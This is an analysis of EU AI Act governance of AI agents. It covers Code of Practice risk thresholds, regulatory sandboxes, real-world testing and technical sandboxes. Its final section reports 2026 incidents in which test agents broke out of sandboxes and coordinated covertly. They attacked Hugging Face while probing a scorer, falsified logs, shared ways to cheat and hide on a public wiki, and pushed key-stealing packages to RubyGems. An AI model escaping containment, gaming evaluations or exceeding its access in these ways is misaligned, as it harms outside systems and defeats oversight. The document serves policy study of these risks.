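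If the laboratory decides that the risk is now acceptable, it explains why in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must describe the evaluations and their results, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and identify foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. The laboratory does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If the Office believes the laboratory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report with the justification and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Office may therefore not see the results of the pause test until three weeks after the model goes on sale.

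The laboratory must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable and has changed. It must do so sooner if a change, such as access to new tools, seriously undermines the justification. If the laboratory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

An incident involving another company's similar model can also be a reason for a provider to update its report. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an agent powered by two OpenAI models compromised the AI development platform Hugging Face. After that, other signatories with similar models arguably had to reconsider their own reports.

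### Who should set the thresholds

The weak point in this process is that the laboratory chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 itself. A competitor could choose 1 in 20, and the original model, with its 3% rate, would have passed that limit without retraining.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers' wide discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the constraints on agents. The Code supports their concern. The provider defines the tiers, designs its own tests, selects the outside evaluators, estimates the risk and makes the decision, and it earns the money if the model is sold. The Code does not expressly forbid the provider from loosening a limit after a bad result, but the provider would have to record and explain the change and keep the framework state-of-the-art.

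The Code is also voluntary, and its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk does not appear in Article 55, which requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The Commission could argue that a company that releases a model with an unacceptable risk has failed to mitigate it. If the company had signed the Code, the Commission could also cite its written commitment and the limit it had chosen. Meta has not signed, so the Commission would have to rely on the article's general wording, though it would presumably use the Code as a benchmark when judging Meta's alternative.

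The case for letting providers set thresholds is that they know how they trained the model, can test versions that nobody outside has seen, and are usually the first to notice a failure. Staes-Polet's *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* says that model providers bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise, although it is discussing their duties in general, not thresholds. Legislators have also had trouble setting thresholds themselves. They chose 10^25 in 2024, and a year later the Code's drafters warned that it might soon stop singling out the most advanced models.

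This is a good argument for having the laboratory measure how often its model cancels a pause, but a much weaker one for letting the laboratory decide how many cancelled pauses the public should accept, because that isn't a technical question. Medicines regulators rely on manufacturers' trial data but decide for themselves whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

The AI Office could take on some of this role under the existing rules. It receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can compare their limits and ask the company with the loosest limits to justify them. Since August 2026, it has also been able to use the Commission's enforcement powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and should not neglect loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

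Unless the AI Office challenges a threshold, the Code mainly holds a provider to a standard it wrote itself. That standard still constrains the provider. The laboratory in the example could not release its original model without breaking its commitment or explaining to the AI Office why it had changed its limit.

### What is left to companies that build agents

Staes-Polet describes a division of labour in which model providers map the general ways harm could arise, the companies that build systems work out specific scenarios, and deployers do something closer to filling in a form. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to reduce once in the model than separately in every agent. The model provider can't do all the work, though, because other risks arise only from a particular combination of tools, software and surroundings,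 which it can't fully anticipate.

The French company therefore still has to decide which tools its agent can use, what information it stores, and which actions need a recruiter's approval. If the company fine-tunes the model, it will not usually take on the laboratory's duties, because the European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only in exceptional cases.

To make these decisions well, the French company would want to know about the cancelled pauses. But the laboratory sends its Model Report to the AI Office, and has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, leaving out sensitive commercial information if it wishes. Article 53 helps more, because it requires the laboratory to give companies that build on the model a "good understanding" of the model's limitations. A tendency to cancel pauses ought to count as a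 limitation, although the laboratory may still protect its trade secrets.

The Code also requires the laboratory to monitor its model in the agents that it sells itself. For other companies' agents, the laboratory relies more on reports from those companies and their users. The Code requires the laboratory to make it easier for them to report serious incidents, for example by telling them which channels to use.

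A company that builds a coding agent on the same model has even fewer obligations. Unless the agent is high-risk, the Act doesn't require the company to test what the agent does with a terminal and a customer's credentials. The laboratory's evaluation may be the only safety test the Act requires for that agent, and the laboratory will have run it with tools and accounts it chose itself.

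## What a regulatory sandbox is and what it can limit

A company that builds a purchasing or coding agent on another company's model can usually sell it without showing it to any authority. If the company wants legal advice before the sale, or an official record of its tests, it can apply to join an AI regulatory sandbox. Articles 57 to 59 of the Act govern sandboxes, and Articles 60 and 61 govern providers' real-world tests outside them.

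The regulatory sandbox comes from financial regulation. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting selected firms test new products on a small scale under its supervision, and explained how existing rules applied to products that the drafters had not imagined. Ahern finds it remarkable that the EU attached the same tool to a law it wrote specifically for AI.

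### From application to exit report

Under Article 57 of the amended AI Act, regulatory sandboxes are for innovative AI systems that providers have not yet sold or put into service. The European Commission sets the detailed rules in a separate regulation. Its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice invited comments on a draft until 13 January 2026. The Commission adopted the final version on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026).

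The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) limits sandbox applications to systems that are not yet on the market or are about to undergo a substantial modification. The authority considers how much the applicant needs the sandbox because of specific regulatory or practical problems, what regulators could learn from the project, and whether it serves the public interest, as well as how mature, economically viable and innovative the proposal is. It has three months to answer, and a rejected applicant can appeal. Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing.

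These criteria favour systems that raise difficult legal questions. The French company's recruitment agent raises many, because all the high-risk requirements will apply to it. Few of the Act's duties apply to a coding agent, so an authority would have less to advise on and would learn less from admitting it. The rules do not exclude such agents, but their case for a place is weaker.

After selection, the provider and the authority agree on a *sandbox plan*. The draft requires it to cover at least:

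- the AI system, the objectives and the scope of the activities;
- a timeline with an end date;
- the legal requirements that the project will examine;
- whether the system processes personal data;
- safeguards against risks, and a procedure for handling serious incidents, where these are "considered necessary and appropriate";
- a plan for any tests in real-world conditions.

Both sides must agree to any later change. During the project, the authority supervises the work and advises the provider on how to meet the Act's requirements. The draft also entitles the authority to request any further information it needs for its supervision. If the system processes personal data, the data-protection authority takes part too.

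At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, their results and the lessons learned. On request, it also gives the provider written proof of the activities completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some products before sale) must take both documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. Neither document is an approval. According to the recitals of the final regulation, which Europalov reproduces, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity. The French company could show its exit report to an official, but it would still have to assess its agent and declare that the agent complies.

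Article 59 lets a provider in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop a system of substantial public interest in a field such as public health, energy or transport safety. For example, a provider might use a hospital's old patient records to develop a system that detects disease. In the 2024 text, the provider may do this only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and the work must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. The provider must also keep the data in a separate, isolated and protected environment and delete them afterwards. This is similar to isolation in the engineer's sense, but its purpose is to protect the records from unauthorised access, and it applies only to projects that rely on Article 59.

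### Suspension, fines and damages

If the tests reveal a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must adequately mitigate it. If effective mitigation is impossible, Article 57(11) lets the authority temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the provider's participation, and the authority must then inform the AI Office. Under the draft implementing act, a breach of the plan was one situation in which an authority could treat mitigation as impossible. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report on the adopted version, says that authorities will have to suspend a project that poses serious and irreparable risks, whereas Article 57 only gives them the power to do so.

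The main legal benefit for participants is protection from fines. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines for infringements of the Act if the participant observes the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection also covers fines under another law, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. FARI's study *From Blueprint to Reality* (June 2025) points out that the Act grants no exemptions from its rules within a sandbox, so the flexibility lies in the limited sanctions.

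It is not obvious what "observing the plan" means when the system being tested is an agent. The plan might limit a purchasing agent to twelve named suppliers. If the agent orders from a thirteenth, against its instructions, the company has arguably failed to observe the plan, even though no employee did anything wrong. The words "in good faith" may not help, because in Article 57(12) they qualify how the company follows the guidance, not how it observes the plan. An authority could read the paragraph more generously, since the Act tells it to use its discretion to support innovation. It is safer for the company to promise something it controls, such as blocking payments to other suppliers, than to promise that the agent will not buy from them.

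Participants stay liable under EU and national law for any harm the experiment causes to third parties, even when they are protected from fines. If the agent mistakenly orders perishable goods and the supplier has to throw them away, the supplier can claim its loss as it could against any other customer. Article 57 does not make the authority's agreement to the plan a defence, although a national court might consider the plan when deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

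### Testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox

A provider of a high-risk system can also test it on real people without joining a sandbox. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the rules for such testing. The rules cover the uses in Annex III and, since the Omnibus, some AI in regulated products.

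Article 60, as adopted in 2024, first requires the provider to submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat both as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. An overworked authority could therefore let a test go ahead without reading the plan.

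The test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why the extension is needed. Qualified people must oversee the test effectively, and the authority can demand information and inspect without warning. As in a sandbox, the provider is liable for damage.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand, except in some law-enforcement tests. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them about the test's nature, purpose, conditions and expected duration, and about any inconvenience it may cause. The provider must also explain that participants may refuse or withdraw without disadvantage, and how they can ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded.

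If the French company tested its agent on sixty nurses, each would have to be free to refuse. A nurse who needs the job may suspect that refusing will count against her, so the hospital would need a recruiter to assess those who refuse on equally good terms. The sample would consist only of nurses willing to let software judge them, and they may differ from those who refuse.

Consent is harder to obtain when an agent chooses whom to contact. A sales agent might write to 500 people whose names it found during the test. The Act defines the subjects of a test as people who "participate" in it, which might not include somebody who only receives an email. If it does include them, the provider can't obtain their consent in advance without knowing who they are. In practice, the provider can solve this by giving the agent a list of people who have already agreed and blocking it from writing to anyone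 else.

The high-risk rules don't begin to apply until December 2027, so the French company could apparently sell its agent to the hospital today without meeting them. To test the same agent under Article 60, it needs approval, consent and an end date. A company that wants to avoid paperwork therefore has little reason to choose the test.

### Whether an agent's actions can be reversed

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This requirement is easy to meet for a program that only gives advice. If the program recommends rejecting a nurse, the recruiter can ignore it, and nothing outside the hospital has changed.

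An agent that acts on its own decisions may leave no time for anyone to disregard them. The word "effectively" in the condition suggests that the provider must be able to undo a decision's consequences as well as the decision itself. Because the article does not mention actions, one could argue that the condition covers only an agent's decision to buy something, and not the purchase. But then a provider could satisfy it by changing a database entry from "buy" to "do not buy" after the goods had arrived. The consent requirement also supports the stricter reading, since telling people how to request a reversal would be nearly pointless if it changed nothing for them.

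On that reading, the condition depends on the particular action and on arrangements that the provider makes before the test.

An agent can correct a mistaken rejection with a second email, but it can't undo sending confidential information to a stranger. A test could therefore limit the agent to writing drafts, or to emailing only people who know the messages are tests.

A purchase is reversible if the seller agrees to cancel it. EU law lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but a hospital is not a consumer, so the provider would need an agreement with each supplier. Even with a full refund, the ward may run out of the right gloves if the agent bought the wrong ones. Deletion is the simplest of the three to reverse, because a backup that the agent can't alter or delete is enough.

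An agent that sends, buys or deletes can therefore often meet the condition, but only if the provider blocks irreversible actions or leaves them to a person. This restriction limits what the test can show. Good performance with drafts, refundable orders and backups does not show how the agent will behave with a customer's live account, particularly if it can tell the difference.

Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems. Purchasing agents, coding agents and personal assistants, which do most of the sending, buying and deleting, are usually not high-risk. Their providers do not have to meet the condition before testing them on the open internet, although other laws may still apply. If such an agent joins a regulatory sandbox, the authority can ask for a similar condition in the sandbox plan.

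### What the plan can limit

A regulatory sandbox is a voluntary, temporary arrangement meant to support innovation and compliance. It does not isolate an agent by itself, and it limits the agent only through the plan that the provider accepts. The authority can refuse to sign a weak plan or suspend the project, but if the agent is not high-risk, the provider can then leave and sell it without the authority's agreement. The authority has its ordinary powers, including those to intervene against dangerous products, whether or not the provider joins a sandbox.

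The AI Act does not require a regulatory sandbox to be an isolated technical environment. Article 57 expressly allows tests in real-world conditions, and the final regulation's recitals merely encourage authorities to offer test facilities or refer participants to them. The word "sandbox" makes this easy to miss. newmoney, for instance, describes the programme as testing unknown or potentially dangerous systems in an isolated digital environment instead of installing them on real infrastructure. Some projects may well work like that, but if a project needs an isolated machine, the plan has to specify it and somebody has to build it.

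A good plan can still be quite restrictive. The following invented example is for a start-up whose agent buys office and cleaning supplies for a hospital.

| Subject | Term in the plan | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Twelve weeks, on working days only | The agent's credentials expire on the last day |
| Spending | At most €200 per order and €1,000 per day | The agent pays with a prepaid card, which the company tops up to €1,000 each morning |
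| Counterparties | Twelve suppliers that have agreed to take part and to accept cancellations within 48 hours | The ordering software has no other recipients |
| Actions | Searching catalogues, comparing prices and placing single orders; no subscriptions or credit | The agent has no general access to email or the web |
| Approval | A hospital buyer confirms any product that the hospital has not ordered before | The order waits in a queue |
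| Logs | Every search, order, blocked attempt and human intervention, with a weekly copy for the authority | Software outside the model writes the log |
| Stopping rule | The agent stops after two blocked attempts in one day, or after placing the same order twice | The software revokes its credentials, and it restarts only with the authority's consent |
| Changes | Any new model version, tool or supplier requires a new agreement | The company stays on the tested version |

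The daily cap matters more than the cap on each order. The agent could spend €900 on printer paper by placing five orders of €180, each within the €200 limit. Over twelve weeks of five working days, the card's daily cap of €1,000 limits total spending to €60,000. The start-up and the authority can work out this maximum without knowing how the agent makes decisions.

The third column matters because telling the model what not to do is not enough, as with the recruitment agent's permissions. If the €1,000 limit were only in the agent's instructions, the authority might learn of a €40,000 order only from the next weekly log, after the money had been spent. With the prepaid card, the payment would fail. An authority that wants the plan to constrain the agent itself, and not only the company, should therefore ask how the company will enforce each term.

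The start-up can list the suppliers in its plan, but not every bad reason for choosing one. For example, the agent might always buy from the supplier with the most flattering product descriptions without breaking any of the plan's terms. The authority could ask for a comparison with a human buyer's choices. That would reveal the pattern if it was strong enough, but it wouldn't prevent the purchases.

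The plan also ends after twelve weeks. If the agent places 20 orders each working day, the test produces 1,200 orders. If none of them is an attempt to order from an unlisted supplier, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence only that the rate of such attempts is below 0.25%. With 1,000 customers, each placing 20 orders a day, that would still allow up to 50 attempts a day. After the plan ends, nothing in the Act would require the start-up to keep the prepaid card or the list of suppliers, because purchasing office supplies is not a high-risk use. The hospital would be wise to require both in its contract.

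A sandbox can still be useful for such an agent. The start-up gets advice on the disclosure rules and on data protection, and the authority sees how an agent fails before many customers have bought it. Authorities must publish annual reports that cover incidents and lessons learned, and these reports may recommend changes to the Act. If several projects found that purchasing agents regularly tried to evade their spending limits, the Commission would have better evidence for new rules than it has now.

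### The sandboxes that exist

The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox in operation. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing by Marcelin from April 2026, reports Ahern's survey of the 27 member states. Only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures account for only 26 states. The briefing dates the results to August 2025, but Ahern's information was as of June 2025. It came from public sources, so some governments may have done more than they had announced.

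The Omnibus moved the deadline back by a year, to 2 August 2027. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) says the delay is meant to give national authorities more time to set up their sandboxes. Member states can also meet the obligation by running a sandbox jointly or joining an existing one, provided this gives them equivalent national coverage.

Spain finished its programme on 12 June 2026. Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the programme received 44 applications, including applications from 18 small and medium-sized companies, six start-ups and one French company. Participants first received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. According to Marcelin, the sandbox hosted 12 high-risk systems. The project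 cost about €4.3 million, or roughly €360,000 per system, though the money also paid for technical guides that other companies can use. In December 2025, the Spanish authority published guidelines based on early experience with the sandbox.

The government called the programme a success, but the results Infobae lists are mostly activities and publications. They do not include how many systems met the requirements by the end or whether any became safer. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so participants were preparing for obligations that the EU postponed within weeks of the programme's end.

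Germany began with a pilot simulation, which Bundesnetzagentur launched in May 2025 with the federal data-protection commissioner and the state of Hesse, according to its *AI regulatory sandboxes* page. The three partners worked through two medical AI systems and published their final report in March 2026. The same page describes EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that offered companies tests in real or simulated environments between October 2025 and June 2026, with room for up to 90 cases.

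None of these accounts mentions an AI agent. This is weak evidence that no agent has taken part, because the authority may publish an exit report only if the provider agrees, and a company might describe its agent as an assistant or a decision tool. The German cases came from medicine and the Spanish ones from the high-risk tier, where a system often produces an assessment and a person acts on it. If authorities have tested limits like those in the start-up's plan on a working agent, they have publicized it little.

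The Omnibus also allows for a sandbox at EU level. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note on the Commission's proposal, the law firm CMS expected the AI Office to operate one from 2028. The final text of Article 57 says only that the AI Office "may" establish it, and gives no date. The sandbox would be for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those from the same corporate group as their underlying model, and small and mid-sized companies would have priority. The American laboratory could apply with its own agent, while the French company would go to a national sandbox even if it used the laboratory's model.

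One advantage of this division for agents is that the AI Office already receives the safety reports on the most capable models, so it could compare a model's test results with the behaviour of an agent built on it. A national authority would normally have only what the agent's provider could tell it. But a large laboratory has lower priority in the EU sandbox than a small company, and it may not want to show an unfinished product to the body that can fine it.

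### What the evidence from finance shows

Financial regulators have used sandboxes for ten years, and in 2024 Ahern identified them in 19 member states. She notes that there is still little empirical research on what they achieve. The best-measured result is that venture investment in financial technology tended to rise when a regulatory sandbox was introduced, according to studies by Cornelli and colleagues and by Goo and Heo. Ahern takes this to suggest that investors welcome lower regulatory risk.

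The explanation is plausible, but the correlation can have other causes. A government that opens a sandbox often wants to attract technology companies, and may offer them tax breaks or easier licences at the same time. Regulators also choose firms that already seem promising, which can make the programme look more effective than it is. The Commission's draft criteria could have the same effect on AI sandboxes, because they emphasise maturity and economic viability.

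In a 2020 World Bank report that Ahern cites, policymakers said sandboxes had mixed effects on competition. The report also found that advice centres can help many firms sooner, while sandboxes use a lot of resources to help a few. Spain's sandbox fits this description, at €4.3 million for 12 systems.

None of these results measures safety. Investment can rise because a product is safer, because the regulator's involvement reassures investors, or because the product reaches the market sooner with its faults unfixed. To learn whether sandboxes prevent harm, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses or accidents between products that went through a sandbox and similar products that did not. Ahern says that testing on a reduced scale lowers the risk to consumers, which is surely true during the test, but it is much less clear whether the product is safer afterwards.

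Small-scale testing may also protect people less well when the product is an agent. If a payment app is tested with 500 customers, the regulator can cap each customer's deposit, and the possible loss is fairly easy to calculate. An agent with 500 users can write to people outside the test or change other companies' systems. Limiting the number of users does little to prevent this, so the start-up's plan restricts the suppliers and the agent's access to the web.

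Regulators introduced financial sandboxes to help firms with rules that fitted new products badly, and some were willing to adapt the rules for participants. The Act's sandboxes offer no such relief. Ahern thinks companies may find them unattractive because of this, because they fear for their trade secrets, and because they get no presumption of conformity at the end. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets that presumption without letting an official watch its tests. For now, the lack of cited standards makes the sandboxes more attractive, since companies have fewer other ways to find out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means.

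### Whether companies will choose the laxest sandbox

Once most member states have a sandbox, a company may be able to choose between them. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers look for the authority that suits them best. Marcelin links the risk to resources, because an authority with little money and few specialists may supervise less strictly. The company could then present a favorable exit report from that authority to the market surveillance authority in its own country, which must give it positive weight.

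Common rules are meant to prevent this. The Commission's implementing regulation applies to every AI sandbox under the Act, and its recitals list avoiding fragmentation as a main purpose. The final recitals are firmer than the draft on the sandbox templates that the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, adopts. The draft asked authorities to "take into account" these templates, while the final version says they should apply the relevant ones and may adjust them only where strictly necessary for a particular project. The Board and the Commission should also evaluate the sandboxes together.

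Common rules of this kind make the procedure similar everywhere, but the limits can still differ in strictness. One authority might cap the purchasing agent's spending at €1,000 a day while another accepts €50,000, and both plans could use the same template and contain a section on safeguards. The draft left the parties to judge whether safeguards were necessary. Neither a template nor an evaluation several years later gives an authority an engineer who knows how an agent might get round a spending limit.

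There is little sign so far that companies are seeking out lenient sandboxes. The French company that applied to Spain's sandbox couldn't have chosen a laxer one, because no other was running. The benefits of a lax authority are also modest. It can offer protection from fines on easier terms and a favourable report, but it can't exempt a company from the Act or approve its product. Those benefits may be enough for a company with a recruitment agent to apply abroad. The start-up with the purchasing agent can avoid a strict authority more simply by not applying to a sandbox.

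The Commission also wants more coordination on sandboxes outside AI. On 9 September 2026, it proposed a non-binding Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general (Divissenko, 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*). Divissenko sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below and build a shared culture of innovation.

Authorities can also diverge within a single country. North Rhine-Westphalia plans to become the first German state with its own AI sandbox. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, Botta (2026) supports the idea but criticises the draft law because it separates sandbox supervision from later market surveillance and splits data protection supervision for no apparent benefit. He expects disputes over responsibility, and more legal uncertainty than innovation. A company could follow the sandbox authority's advice in full and then, once its system is on the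 market, answer to a different authority that must take the exit report into account but doesn't have to agree with it.

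## Technical sandboxes and the agents that got out of them in 2026

A technical sandbox limits what a running agent can reach. The prepaid card and restricted ordering software in the start-up's plan are parts of one, and they would work just as well if no authority had seen the plan. In 2026, agents from several AI companies acted on real systems that their developers had not meant them to touch, and in most of the known cases the public found out only months later.

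### The parts of a technical sandbox

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and restrict what code it can run.

A well-equipped sandbox has five parts. Suppose a travel company wants a coding agent to repair its booking website:

- The agent works on a separate machine with a copy of the website, so a file it deletes by mistake is only a copy.
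- Limits on network access let the machine connect to a few listed addresses, such as a store of software packages.
- The agent has narrow credentials, which open the copied database and nothing else, and which expire when the job ends.
- Some actions need approval. A person or a separate program has to confirm the repair before it goes onto the live website.
- Software outside the model keeps logs, and somebody with the authority to stop the agent reads them.

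The parts can make up for each other's failures. If the agent takes control of its machine, the network limits should still keep it away from other companies. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends much the same measures and notes that they predate AI agents.

Most agents would be useless in complete isolation, because a coding agent needs to install software packages and an agent that books travel needs to reach airlines. Most sandboxes therefore have openings, and the strength of a sandbox depends on how well the company guards them. OpenAI, for example, let agents without internet access use an internal service to install software.

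A technical sandbox differs from a regulatory one in almost every practical respect:

| | Regulatory sandbox | Technical sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A public authority, together with the provider | The company that builds, tests or uses the agent |
| What it limits | What the provider may do under the agreed plan | What the running agent can reach |
| How fast it acts | After the authority has learned of a problem and made a decision | Before the action takes effect, if the control holds |
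| What happens when it fails | The authority can suspend the project, and the provider may lose its protection from fines | The agent acts on outside systems, possibly without the company noticing |

### Keeping thieves out and keeping the agent in

The AI Act has no general rule that an agent must run in a technical sandbox. Its clearest requirement for an isolated environment, in Article 59, is meant to protect personal data that a provider reuses. Any wider duty to isolate an agent would have to follow from a more general provision, most likely the rules on cybersecurity.

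Cybersecurity can mean protecting a model from theft and tampering, or protecting other people's systems from being broken into by an agent. One measure may not do both. Suppose a model's parameters fill one terabyte, and the laboratory lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its network. A thief would need at least 100 days to copy the model, but the commands an agent needs to attack another company might take up only a few kilobytes.

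Article 15(5), on high-risk systems, covers security against outsiders, such as a job applicant who hides instructions in her CV. This also protects other people if the hidden text would make the agent send out confidential files. But the article refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't cover an agent that attacks another company without an outsider prompting it.

Article 55(1)(d), the cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk, likewise protects the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and "circumvention of safety measures". A model that evades its own controls might fit the last phrase, but the recital is about malicious use and attacks, which suggests a human attacker.

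The sixth safety and security commitment in the Code of Practice aims to keep risks at an acceptable level from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of a model. The provider has to specify which attackers its defences should withstand, including outsiders and insiders, and protect the model against them. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider, which could copy itself out or commit sabotage. Its measures against insider threats include sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines.

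That commitment is the closest these texts come to requiring a technical sandbox for an agent. It aims to prevent theft of the model, though a sandbox built for that purpose would probably protect other companies too. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download, which makes sense if the concern is theft, because a thief could get a better model for free. The exemption wouldn't make sense if the aim were containment, since an agent built on the weaker model can still damage other people's systems.

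The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to mitigate systemic risks is a better basis for containment. Under the Code, those risks include loss of control and large-scale cyber-attacks. But the provider decides whether isolation is the right way to reduce them, and how far the duty applies while a model is still being tested is a separate question.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents running on its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards reduced so that the test would show their full abilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

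METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Agents had been getting past their limits for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one left a note asking other agents for help on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

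Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

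Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own dates support this. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the message board was, although another team had seen activity on it in May.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events and an intrusion that spread over a weekend. A later timeline by the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or about 163 an hour for nearly four and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, so some of the actions probably took place elsewhere. The count includes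 only actions that investigators could recover.

Hugging Face concluded from these records that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found an improper way to produce the answers, but assumed the scorer would check how they had produced them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

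Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the board, and the ability to work for longer is a selling point for commercial agents.

All five parts of the sandbox failed or were missing. Some agents took control of the machine running their sandbox. The network limits depended on a shared service that the agents breached, and many agents had the same credential for it. OpenAI had not switched on the automatic review that it recommends to customers. According to its preliminary experiments, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. People received alerts but let the test continue.

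The logs may not have been fully reliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records, but METR's finding is another reason to keep logs where agents can't access them.

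This case is better documented than the others, though much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR's two researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. Because there was so much to read, the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who says such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. Hugging Face's records are the main independent check, and they fit OpenAI's dates for the break-in.

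### Agents that already had access to the web

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a test in which other OpenAI agents, doing ordinary research with supposedly controlled access to the web, discovered that they could also write to public wikis.

The agents mainly used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. The activity began in May. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages.

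Outside researchers found the edits in late August and published their report on 4 September. Unnamed sources cited by Seetharaman and Satter said OpenAI had known for weeks. The company later said it had regarded the case as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

Accounts differ on how the episode ended. Nolan reports that the agents were active for roughly two months and stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which would suggest that someone at the company found them and shut them down. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees began visiting only after the activity had ended, which leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI noticed it earlier.

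RubyGems, which distributes packages for the programming language Ruby, had a similar problem earlier. Agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, and RubyGems closed new registrations for four days. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents used the packages to collect public information from UK local government websites. They also tried to steal users' keys, although RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded.

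RubyGems noticed the attack almost at once, and Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* covered it that week. Four months later, on 11 September, researchers attributed it to OpenAI's agents, partly because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform but said they were carrying out "benign tasks", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The tasks may well have been benign, but trying to steal keys was not. RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages, so TechRadar's headline overstates the evidence.

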